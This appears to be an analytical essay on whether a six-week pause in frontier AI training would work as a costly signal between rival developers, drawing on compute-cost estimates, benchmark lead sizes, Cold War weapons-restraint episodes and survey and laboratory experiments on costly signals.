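Small experiments bring in no money, but they can make up some of the lost time. Suppose a 12-week training run is delayed by six weeks, and during the delay researchers find a method that needs a sixth less computing. The run then takes 10 weeks and finishes four weeks late instead of six. If the developer also receives 20% more chips during the delay, the run takes a little over eight weeks and finishes about two weeks late.

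Some of these improvements would have come without the delay, but the original run would have started too early to use them. The delayed model may therefore be better, but the developer has to manage for six weeks without the model it had planned. This matters more as AI does more of the research, because a late model also delays the research it would have helped with. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI reported that METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI.

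Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time a developer would still lose. In a model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, which studies how AI might speed up its own development, delaying one training run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the loss. The estimate also covers only the arrival of dangerous capabilities, so the next model could still reach customers six weeks late.

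The effect is much larger in the same forecasting model when a shorter restriction applies to research. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to make future models more capable. If developers kept to this rule throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, Lifland predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The rule applies to every new model and slows the work that a developer would otherwise use to catch up. These predictions are medians from one group's model, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high.

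| Use of the chips for six weeks | Money | Time lost | Return to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Up to about $1.4 billion in computing bills with no return | Close to six weeks | The chips are free at once |
| Serving customers | Sales may exceed the computing bills | Close to six weeks | The developer must turn customers away or wait for new chips |
| Smaller-scale research | The bills remain, but they pay for useful results | Two to three days in Lifland's model | The developer can stop the experiments and start the run with better methods |

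### How much of a lead six weeks gives up

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of AI models into a single index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points.

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 162.5 on the index and OpenAI's scored 161.7. A six-week loss would have been about twice that 0.8-point lead. The lead is uncertain because Epoch's margin of error for each score is about three points either way.

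This calculation assumes that the developer would otherwise have advanced at the average pace of the frontier, that its rivals keep to that pace, and that its own progress stops completely during the pause. If research continues, 1.6 points is an upper estimate of how far the developer would fall behind. Losing two or three days would put it only about 0.1 points behind. But if AI doubled the pace of the whole index, as METR thinks it has doubled Anthropic's pace on some tasks, a complete six-week stop would put the developer more than three points behind.

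Real models also improve in jumps. Anthropic's best score rose by almost five points in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8. Delaying a model like Fable 5 by six weeks would have kept Anthropic's best score nearly five points lower during those weeks, but perhaps no lower afterwards.

### How far apart the developers are

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial." He reasoned that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These figures are the largest leads he thinks likely, not averages, and he did not specify how he measured them. He also had an interest in making six weeks look like a long time.

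Epoch's scores allow a separate estimate, if 14 points count as one year:

| Lead | Basis | Size of the lead | Share that a full six-week loss would use up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over OpenAI | Epoch's index, 1 September 2026 | 0.8 points, or about three weeks | About 200% |
| Anthropic over Google DeepMind | The same | 5.4 points, or about 20 weeks | 30% |
| Anthropic over Moonshot, the leading Chinese developer | The same | 5.2 points, or about 19 weeks | 31% |
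| One American developer over another | Amodei's "a few months", taken as three | 13 weeks at most | 46% or more |
| American developers over Chinese ones | Amodei | 26 to 52 weeks at most | 12% to 23% or more |

The lead over Moonshot can also be measured by release dates. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3 points. The first American model to score higher, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, came out on 5 March, 19 weeks earlier, so both methods give the same answer. Both cover only models that Epoch has tested, so Amodei's higher figures may be closer to the truth if American laboratories have better unreleased models.

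The ranking also depends on the task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 equal scores on its coding index in September. But on a test of work from 44 occupations, Astra did worse than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a rival considers the two companies equal might therefore depend on whether it cares more about coding or office work.

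A developer that paused for six weeks could lose first place in the United States, but on these figures it would still be about three months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor, so a pause of this length would matter more to OpenAI than to the Chinese government. Anthropic would have to stop completely for more than four months to lose its whole lead over Moonshot. If it continued its research and lost time only at the rate in Lifland's model, the pause would have to last more than five years.

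### Catching up after a pause

A developer that falls behind will stay behind by the same amount of time if it resumes at the same speed as its rivals. To catch up, it has to move faster than they do for a while, using better methods or more chips.

Little evidence exists on how often this happens. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Epoch's scores fit that account. The top score among OpenAI's released models rose from 156.2 in early February to 161.7 in late April, and Fable 5, released in June, scored only 0.8 points higher. But Anthropic had delayed a release, not training, so it could keep learning from Mythos while competitors' released models caught up.

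OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026. It has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI evidently remained competitive despite the pauses, but outsiders cannot tell how much earlier it would have released the new model without them.

### Which costs an exploiting developer can avoid

A developer that exploits a pause can avoid the cost of idle chips by using them to serve customers. It can also recover most of the lost time through research, especially if it calls that research safety work. Safety research is often hard to distinguish from capabilities research, since a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful.

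A developer can time a pause to suit its own schedule. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining, the long first stage of training, on one set of models and would have spent the next weeks anyway on post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. Nothing shows that Anthropic did this, but a developer in that position would lose nothing by announcing a six-week delay to pretraining. A restrained developer that stops because it has found a danger has less choice about when to stop.

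Some losses are harder to avoid. A developer that puts off its largest runs for many months will eventually lack results it cannot get any other way, because small experiments do not always predict how a very large model will behave. It will also lose customers if its competitors release clearly better models. Both types face these losses, but they take months to build up.

In a short pause, the restrained developer may lose more time than the exploiting one. Suppose both announce a six-week delay. The restrained developer also moves its researchers to safety work and forbids experiments that would make its models more capable, so it loses up to 42 days. The exploiting developer delays only the training run and gives the freed chips to its researchers, so it loses two or three days in Lifland's model. For the pause to hurt the exploiting developer more, as separation requires, each lost day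 would have to hurt it at least 14 times as much as it hurts the restrained one.

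## Did weapons restraint persuade rivals because it was hard to undo?

A familiar claim is that dismantling weapons reassures a rival because it is hard to undo, while merely ceasing to test or build them does not. If so, that counts against any easily reversible pause in AI development. Five episodes between 1958 and 1993 allow a rough check. In two, a government destroyed its weapons, and in two others it only stopped testing them. In the fifth, in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed some weapons and stored others.

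Whether a rival believed in the other side's restraint and whether it stopped too are separate questions, and in these cases the answers often differ. A rival may accept that the other side has stopped but still doubt its intentions, or it may trust those intentions and carry on anyway for its own reasons.

### The end of the American biological weapons program

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defense. Between 1970 and 1972, the government disposed of all its biological agents and munitions while American and foreign journalists watched (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). About 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs, according to *Biohazard*, the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former manager in the Soviet program. Most of the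 buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the center of the American program, went to the National Cancer Institute.

Moscow responded well in public. In 1971 it dropped its opposition to a treaty banning biological weapons, and in April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. But it was also secretly expanding its own biological weapons program. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the approval of this massive expansion to the end of 1971, two years after Nixon's announcement and a few months before the signing. The enlarged program had 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight reserve plants that together could start producing agents by the thousands of tons within a year of an order.

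Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet scientists for their history of the program. All those who had worked in secret laboratories remembered KGB briefings at which officers told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Alibek recalled, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." He and his colleagues noticed that an army medical unit at Fort Detrick was growing and had hired former weapons scientists. Its stated purpose was defense, but they assumed this was a cover, as it was for their own organization.

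Soviet officials were no happier after visiting. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four around former weapons buildings and complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so the buildings were much as the Army had left them.

A better tour would not have settled the matter, because the usual Soviet story was that the United States had closed its government laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. The Americans could not disprove that by stripping Fort Detrick, however thoroughly they did it. The absence of a stockpile also proved little to the Soviets, whose own program included plants that would make most of the agent only when war was near.

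The Soviets eventually got much better access, but it made little difference. In December 1991 a delegation that included Alibek toured several American sites. At the Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas he found dust on the floor, waste tanks with cracking insulation and an abandoned notebook from 1973. He concluded that the Americans had told the truth. A colonel in the delegation was less sure and stopped the bus to climb a water tower. The delegation wrote a ten-page report, and Alibek writes that his superior attached a summary claiming the visit had proved that an American weapons program existed.

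The Los Angeles Times article *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* quotes a critic who found some of Alibek's recollections "more fanciful than precise", particularly about work he had only heard of from others. But Alibek took part in the 1991 tour, so his account of it is at least first-hand.

### Did disbelief enlarge the Soviet program?

Soviet officials had one good reason to be suspicious. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the biological program was continuing in secret. Leitenberg reports that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and that the operation ended by the middle of that year.

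Sources disagree about how much harm the lie did. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the joint history, says the lie may have reinforced an existing belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a stronger claim from the same book, that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were doing the same. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the lie had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He adds that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence of what leaders thought in 1971.

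*Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a blog post on the same book, gives the simpler explanation that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating because they would have cheated in their place. If so, a rival's own habits are an obstacle to reassurance that the side showing restraint can't remove.

The expansion also had causes largely unrelated to Nixon. Zilinskas gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who saw that Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Ovchinnikov reportedly said the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. His ally in the military was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological program and wanted to keep it. The General Staff believed the Soviet Union trailed the United States in military technology, and Soviet troops had fought China on the border in 1969. Leonid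 Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, may also have welcomed a large weapons program as an answer to colleagues who disliked his warmer relations with Washington.

Smirnov had opponents in the defense ministry who considered biological weapons useless, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Claiming that the Americans had a secret program was the ideal way to answer them. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services would have known from their own raw reports that the Americans had stopped, and Alibek also came to believe that the most senior officials must have known. If they are right, Nixon's decision convinced the people with the best information, but they had no incentive to tell others.

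Researchers can't check any of this against the Soviet decision papers of the time, which remain secret. But the case shows that a government can destroy a whole class of weapons in front of journalists without getting restraint in return.

The renunciation of biological weapons may also have been a weak signal because it served American interests. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who argued for the renunciation at the time, rejects the idea that Washington thought the weapons ineffective. In PBS's *Plague War*, he explains that the United States could already destroy whole countries with nuclear weapons and had no reason to pioneer another method that poorer states might copy. By this reasoning, a hostile United States would also have given up biological weapons, so Moscow could learn little about American intentions even if it believed the announcement.

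### South Africa's secret bombs

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after he took office in 1989. Technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the highly enriched uranium and recast it for storage. They had largely finished by July 1991, when South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993.

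For those first years the dismantling could not reassure anyone, because only a small circle knew of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in late 1991, and some foreign officials suspected that South Africa had kept back uranium or even weapons. The early uranium accounts did not quite balance, and the government had shredded many of the program's documents. After de Klerk's speech, South Africa let the inspectors visit former weapons sites and interview staff. The inspectors compared the uranium with the enrichment plant's operating records and found no sign that any was missing. Foreign governments then largely accepted that South Africa had dismantled its weapons.

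South Africa, often cited as the model of irreversible disarmament, kept the part of a bomb that is hardest to make. Its highly enriched uranium, usually put at about 220 kilograms, stayed in the country under IAEA safeguards, and the United States later tried and failed to have it removed. Because the bombs had used the simplest known design, a government with that uranium and a few experienced engineers might have rebuilt one within months. Other states could accept this because inspectors counted the material regularly and would probably have noticed if any had gone missing.

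South Africa also gave up little by dismantling its bombs. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs stood in the way of better relations with the West. De Klerk's government was preparing to negotiate about majority rule, and many observers suspect that it did not want to hand nuclear weapons to its successors. Like scrapping missiles that were already due for retirement, the dismantling was better evidence of changed circumstances than of goodwill. The case shows how outsiders came to believe a disarmament claim, but it offers little evidence of how a rival responds to one, because no neighbor had bombs to give up in return.

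### Thirty-four months without a nuclear test

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests began badly. At the end of March the Soviet Union said it would stop testing, just after completing a large series. The United States and Britain were about to begin their own series, so they dismissed the offer as propaganda and went ahead. In August President Eisenhower proposed that all three stop for a year once talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October. Soviet scientists resumed testing in the autumn and exploded their last two bombs in the first days of November. After that, none of the three tested a nuclear weapon for almost 34 months.

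No treaty required the pause in nuclear testing, and no inspectors monitored it. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing whenever it gave notice. Large explosions in the air were easy to detect from abroad, but small ones underground were not, and some American officials suspected the Soviet Union of testing secretly. In the summer of 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reviewed the question for President John F. Kennedy. It found that secret tests were possible but that there was no evidence of any. During the pause, American scientists ran experiments at Los Alamos that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that they were too small to count as weapons tests.

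In July 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later recalled that he passed Khrushchev a note in which he argued that new tests would mainly help the Americans, and that Khrushchev publicly rebuked him for it. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August, during its conflict with the United States over Berlin. Soviet scientists set off the first explosion on 1 September and more than 40 others in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested.

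The Americans noticed the Soviet tests at once but could not respond equally fast. They tested underground within two weeks, but did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets resumed. In a speech that March, Kennedy accused Moscow of preparing secretly for many months while it negotiated. He also argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists waiting for an experiment that might never happen, and vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. Both sides were able to restart, but the Soviets had a large head start because they chose the date.

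The moratorium alone does not prove the skeptics right. In June 1963, 15 months after ruling out such promises, Kennedy made another reversible and uninspected one, that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The promise covered only explosions that each side could detect from outside, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

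### Gorbachev stops alone

Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing began on 6 August 1985. He extended it repeatedly while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In late 1986 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987 and the Soviet Union followed 23 days later, so Soviet test sites and crews had evidently stayed ready.

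The Reagan administration called the Soviet moratorium propaganda, noting that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests. This was a fair complaint, as it had been about the Soviet pause in March 1958. But it became weaker as the moratorium continued, because a country that doesn't need to test for six months may badly want to after eighteen.

Gorbachev's extensions of the Soviet nuclear test moratorium did not change American policy, because Washington's main objection was that the United States had to test nuclear weapons for as long as it relied on them, both to keep them reliable and to develop new ones. That objection would have applied even if American officials had trusted Gorbachev completely.

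The US government also doubted Soviet honesty about testing. It had accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding an agreed limit of 150 kilotons, and it doubted that seismometers outside the country could detect small explosions. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place instruments near both countries' main test sites. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometers from the Soviet site. No Americans had been allowed to monitor there before. They could confirm that no tests were taking place, but when the Soviet Union resumed testing, they had to switch off their instruments during the explosions and so could not study them.

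Congress was more receptive to the moratorium. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union also held back and accepted monitoring. It dropped the measure in October, just before Ronald Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The private seismologists had shown that such access was possible, but relations had improved so much by 1988 that nobody can say how much their work contributed.

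Doubts about Soviet honesty were reasonable, though few Americans could have known why. According to Leitenberg, Politburo documents show that the leadership was discussing its illegal biological weapons program by November 1986, while the test moratorium was still in force. Gorbachev later denied the program's existence to American and British leaders. He seems to have sincerely wanted to end nuclear tests, but a rival would have been wrong to infer from this that he was honest about weapons in general.

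### The cuts of 1991

The Soviet Union was collapsing by the time Gorbachev and Washington next exchanged unilateral steps. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. As Koch (2018) describes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, the United States would destroy about 2,100 nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles, most of which it kept in Europe. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons (those for use on or near a battlefield) from its ships, then destroy about half of the navy's stock and store the rest. Its strategic bombers would no longer stand ready to take off at short notice.

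Gorbachev learned of this only hours before the public did. Eight days later, an American delegation landed in Moscow to argue for a positive reply, and Soviet officials handed its leader a speech that already contained one. Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery, land mines and warheads for short-range missiles, to remove the navy's tactical weapons from deployment, and to take his own bombers off alert. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* cites the historian Raymond Garthoff, who described the exchange as an arms race in reverse. Neither side had signed anything or agreed to inspections.

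The package mixed permanent and temporary steps, so it comes close to testing the common claim that rivals reward only what is hard to undo. Gorbachev matched the destruction of artillery shells, but he also matched the change in bomber alert, even though an order could reverse it within a day or so. Each government accepted the steps that suited it. Gorbachev did not take up Bush's proposal to eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads, although that would have been much harder to undo, and Washington refused to remove its remaining nuclear bombs from Europe.

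Many of the steps also involved little sacrifice. Earlier that month the Senate had voted against funding three of the missile programs that Bush cancelled, and NATO allies were increasingly unwilling to accept new ground-based nuclear weapons. Three of the submarines that Gorbachev withdrew were already due for elimination, and according to a declassified American assessment from that October, his figures included missiles his forces had already deactivated (Greenewald 2018). The Soviet leadership was also interested in saving money. The introduction to the declassified record lists internal Soviet estimates of the savings from the cuts (History News Network 2016).

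When Bush cut nuclear weapons in 1991, he was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Bush therefore did not have to convince a reluctant Moscow that cuts were safe.

American analysts seem to have worried less about Gorbachev's sincerity than about his power. In a November 1991 assessment, reproduced in part by the Center for History and New Media, the CIA estimated that his pledges would destroy almost 75% of the Soviet stock of tactical warheads, but doubted that he could carry them out. According to a Soviet outline preserved in the diary of Gorbachev's aide Chernyaev, a committee of ministries and four republics, including Ukraine and Kazakhstan, was to oversee the measures, but the Soviet Union dissolved within three months of the pledges.

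Koch identifies one group to whom destruction probably did matter, the leaders of Soviet republics that were about to become independent. Many Soviet tactical weapons were in these republics. The leaders might have refused to send them to Russia if this would enlarge the Russian arsenal, but they had less reason to object if Russia was going to destroy the weapons.

Koch considers the extent of Russian compliance with the initiatives uncertain. The two sides exchanged detailed progress reports at first, but Russia's became less informative and then stopped. "Central storage" apparently meant only that a different part of the defense ministry would control Moscow's remaining warheads, though many American observers had understood it to mean that Moscow would move them well away from military bases. Russian officials have since denied that the pledges still bind them. The officials Koch interviewed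 nevertheless regard the initiatives as a success, partly because the United States had been willing to make its own cuts whatever Moscow did.

### What best explains the responses

| Case | What the government gave up | How fast it could return | What rivals could see | What they believed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, biological weapons, 1969 | All agents and munitions; it converted its plants | Research at once, a large stockpile probably in years | The disposal, but not whether work continued elsewhere | Soviet scientists disbelieved it; their leaders may have known better | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly enlarged its program |
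| South Africa, nuclear bombs, 1989–1993 | Six bombs, but not the uranium | Perhaps months to a first bomb | Nothing at first, then inspectors' findings | They were suspicious until the inspections | They accepted the claim; no neighbor had bombs to give up |
| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Nuclear tests by three states | Two weeks for an American underground test, nearly eight months for one in the air | Large tests, but not all small ones | Some Americans suspected cheating without evidence | All three held back for almost 34 months |
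| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–1987 | Soviet nuclear tests | About three weeks | Large tests from abroad, smaller ones from Kazakhstan after July 1986 | Washington called it propaganda | Washington kept testing |
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Thousands of tactical weapons, some destroyed and some stored; bomber alert | About a day for bombers, years for destroyed weapons | Voluntary reports, which later stopped | The CIA doubted Gorbachev's ability to deliver | Moscow matched most steps within eight days |

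Reversibility is a poor guide to how rivals reacted in these cases. The most thorough destruction did not lead rivals to show restraint, while a moratorium that any party could end held for nearly three years. South Africa's dismantling did convince outsiders, but only after inspections, and it left the means to rebuild. Destruction still protects rivals if a new government takes over in the state that disarmed. The doubts about Russia since the 1990s concern weapons it may have kept, whereas the artillery shells the Americans destroyed cannot be redeployed. But this protection matters in later years and did not decide how rivals reacted at the time.

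How much a government gave up predicted its rival's response even less well than how hard the gesture was to undo. Of the five gestures, Gorbachev's first moratorium probably gave up the most that the government still wanted, since his scientists did no testing while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Yet it had the least effect on the government it was aimed at. The 1991 initiatives got the quickest response, although they mostly disposed of weapons their owners no longer wanted. This does not refute the theory of costly signals, which predicts what a rival will believe, not what it will do. But it suggests that a government hoping its rivals will copy its restraint should consider more than how much it gives up.

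Rivals' trust in weapons restraint depended partly on whether they would notice a secret return, which mattered more than whether they could watch the dismantling. Other states would detect a return to atmospheric nuclear testing almost immediately, so a test moratorium is hard to end secretly even though it is easy to end. Biological weapons work is hard to tell from medical research and fits into ordinary buildings, so a state that has disarmed can resume it without anyone knowing. The Soviet Union began expanding its biological program at the end of 1971. Western governments had already suspected a program, but they learned its details only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989, almost 18 years after the expansion began.

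Quickly detecting that a rival has resumed testing is not enough if responding takes a long time. The United States detected the Soviet tests of September 1961 at once, but then spent nearly eight months preparing its own atmospheric tests. A laboratory that joins an AI pause therefore has to consider its own restart time as well as its competitor's.

The political setting fits the responses best, since rivals matched restraint when they already had their own reasons to hold back. In 1958 all three governments faced public anger about radioactive fallout, and in 1991 both wanted fewer tactical weapons for reasons of safety and money. But in 1985 Washington wanted to go on testing, and in 1971 powerful people in Moscow wanted to use new genetic techniques for weapons.

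Gorbachev's two moratoriums on nuclear testing are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. The one-year moratorium in his October 1991 reply to Bush was as easy to end as the one he began in 1985. Bush had told him a week earlier that the United States was reluctant to follow, but in the autumn of 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests. The Cold War had ended between Gorbachev's two moratoriums, but monitoring methods had also improved, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the political change.

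Another weakness of explaining a state's response by its political setting is that this is easy to do afterwards. A historian who knows that a state reciprocated will always find some reason why it wanted to. Such reasons help predict a response only if they are visible beforehand. For 1991, they were visible in the Senate's votes and Gorbachev's earlier proposals. In 1985, Washington openly said that it intended to keep testing. The Soviet motives of 1971, by contrast, have mostly been reconstructed from interviews held decades later.

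### How little five cases can prove

Only four of the cases had a rival that could have followed suit. If a factor had no influence and was present or absent at random, it would match the outcome in all four cases one time in 16. The political setting alone is broad enough to include ten factors, and a historian who tried ten unrelated ones would have about a 48% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

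The cases also influenced one another. Khrushchev's surprise resumption of nuclear testing in 1961 gave American officials a reason to distrust moratoria for decades, which hurt Gorbachev's offer in 1985. Four of the five cases involve the same two superpowers, and three fall within eight years of one another at the end of the Cold War. The cases are well known because something dramatic happened, and the set leaves out quieter examples of restraint that rivals matched or ignored.

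The five cases show that dismantling weapons does not always persuade rivals, since one public act of destruction brought no restraint, and that a moratorium sometimes can, since one reversible halt lasted 34 months. They cannot show whether irreversibility helps on average, other things being equal, because the cases differed in other ways too. Governments mostly destroyed weapons they no longer wanted. None of the five resembles the case that would be most informative, in which a state destroyed a weapon it still badly wanted in front of a rival that feared it.

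## How do people judge costly signals in experiments?

Experiments can isolate the effect of a signal's cost, which the history of weapons restraint cannot. Researchers randomly assign people to read slightly different stories or play a game with slightly different payoffs, so a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from what the researchers changed. Most of this work deals with threats, but a few studies test promises of restraint, which are closer to a pause in AI development. None of the researchers below asked about AI.

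### Small costs and large ones

In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All of them read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They then read what the threat cost X, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). Each person saw one of 12 versions, which combined a cost level of 0, 2 or 10 with one of four cost types (sunk, tied-hands, installment or reducible). About 140 people saw each version.

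Quek asked how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed, and scored the answers from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Quek left the countries unnamed so that opinions about real ones would not affect the answers.

| Kind of cost | Average score at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
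| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made threats more believable, most clearly when the cost was reducible or sunk. Quek claims this for all four mechanisms in the abstract, but the evidence on installment costs is weak. If they had no effect, a difference as large as the one between 4.00 and 4.35 would still occur about 15% of the time. Quek suggests that people discount costs the sender has yet to incur. If so, a developer that announces a long pause may get less credit on the first day than it hopes for.

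A cost of 2 raised the score only when it was reducible. For the other three kinds of cost, the score was slightly lower at 2 than at 0. None of these declines is statistically significant alone, and differences that large across all three would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Quek connects the pattern to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. The respondents knew the scale went up to 10, so they could see that X had chosen a very low cost.

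A short pause may look half-hearted for the same reason. Six weeks of idle chips would cost Anthropic up to about $1.4 billion, or roughly 1% of the funds it held in October 2026. A rival that made this comparison might find the pause no more convincing than an announcement. The cost would grow if the pause continued, but Quek tested no costs between 2 and 10, so the results do not show how large a cost must be for people to take it seriously.

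In Quek's story, once Z refuses to withdraw, a reducible cost of 2 and a tied-hands cost of 2 leave X in the same position, because either way X loses nothing if it fights and 2 if it doesn't. Yet the reducible cost raised credibility by 0.93 points and the tied-hands cost did not raise it. People may be more impressed by something the sender has already handed over than by an equal penalty it would pay later. If so, a developer that handed over its chips as a deposit would reassure a rival more than one that signed a contract with a penalty clause.

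The wording of the questions makes this conclusion less certain. At a cost of 0, all four versions describe the same costless threat, but their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45, a gap larger than the effect of the highest sunk cost. In the tied-hands version, Quek told respondents that X "will pay a cost of 0 if X fulfills its threat", which some may have understood to mean that the war itself would be free. The reducible-cost version had the lowest score at a cost of 0, so it had the most room to rise. At a cost of 2, the tied-hands threat was still slightly more credible than the reducible one.

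### When the cost works but nobody notices

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had earlier tested a sunk cost of 2 in games rather than a survey. One player threatened another and chose whether to pay for the threat. The other player then decided whether to give way. Quek set the payoffs so that, in theory, only a player with high resolve would pay.

Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, since those whom Quek had randomly given high resolve were more likely to pay. But receivers were just as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Costless threats worked on 51% of receivers in an online version of the experiment and 56% in a laboratory version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

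These results suggest that, contrary to the theory, people respond more to how large a sacrifice looks than to whether a bluffer would have made it. A developer could therefore pause for exactly the right length of time to distinguish itself from an exploiting developer, and its rival might still learn nothing because it had not worked out how much an exploiting developer would have lost by pausing.

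### Politicians and prior opinions

People who hold power may read signals differently than students and website users do. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, therefore ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved a country seemed to the politicians, as they did for the public.

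The politicians disagreed about how credible the signals were, though. Their general attitudes to foreign policy explained the disagreement, but their military and political experience did not. A developer trying to predict how a government will interpret its pause may therefore learn more from the officials' existing views on foreign policy than from their experience.

In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun report two survey experiments in which Americans judged Iran's intentions in the context of the 2015 nuclear deal. Costly signals of peaceful intent drove opinions further apart, because the people who least needed reassurance changed their minds most, while the most suspicious hardly changed theirs.

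Kertzer and the Rathbuns attribute suspicious people's weak response to motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting information that fits one's beliefs and dismissing information that doesn't. But a weak response might also be logical if a suspicious person thinks a developer that would exploit others' restraint is just as likely to pause as one that is truly restrained. Either way, a pause may mostly encourage people in a rival government or company who already favored restraint. If those people gained influence, the pause could affect policy without persuading their opponents.

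### Reassurance in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had people send reassuring signals as well as interpret them. At Purdue University, 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played Kydd's two-round game of trust for money. Before each game, the computer secretly assigned each player to be restrained or exploiting and paired the players at random. Each session had between 24 and 43 games.

The second-round payoffs followed the pattern in Kydd's model and ranged from nothing to $1. The first-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. Players knew the probability that their partner was restrained, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. After the first round, they guessed their partner's type and earned $0.50 if they were right.

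Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. When the first-round stakes were lowest, restrained players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a partner could learn very little from cooperation. At the highest stakes, their share was nearly 85%. Players trusted a partner more after a riskier gesture. But restrained players were less willing to make risky gestures, so two restrained players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate.

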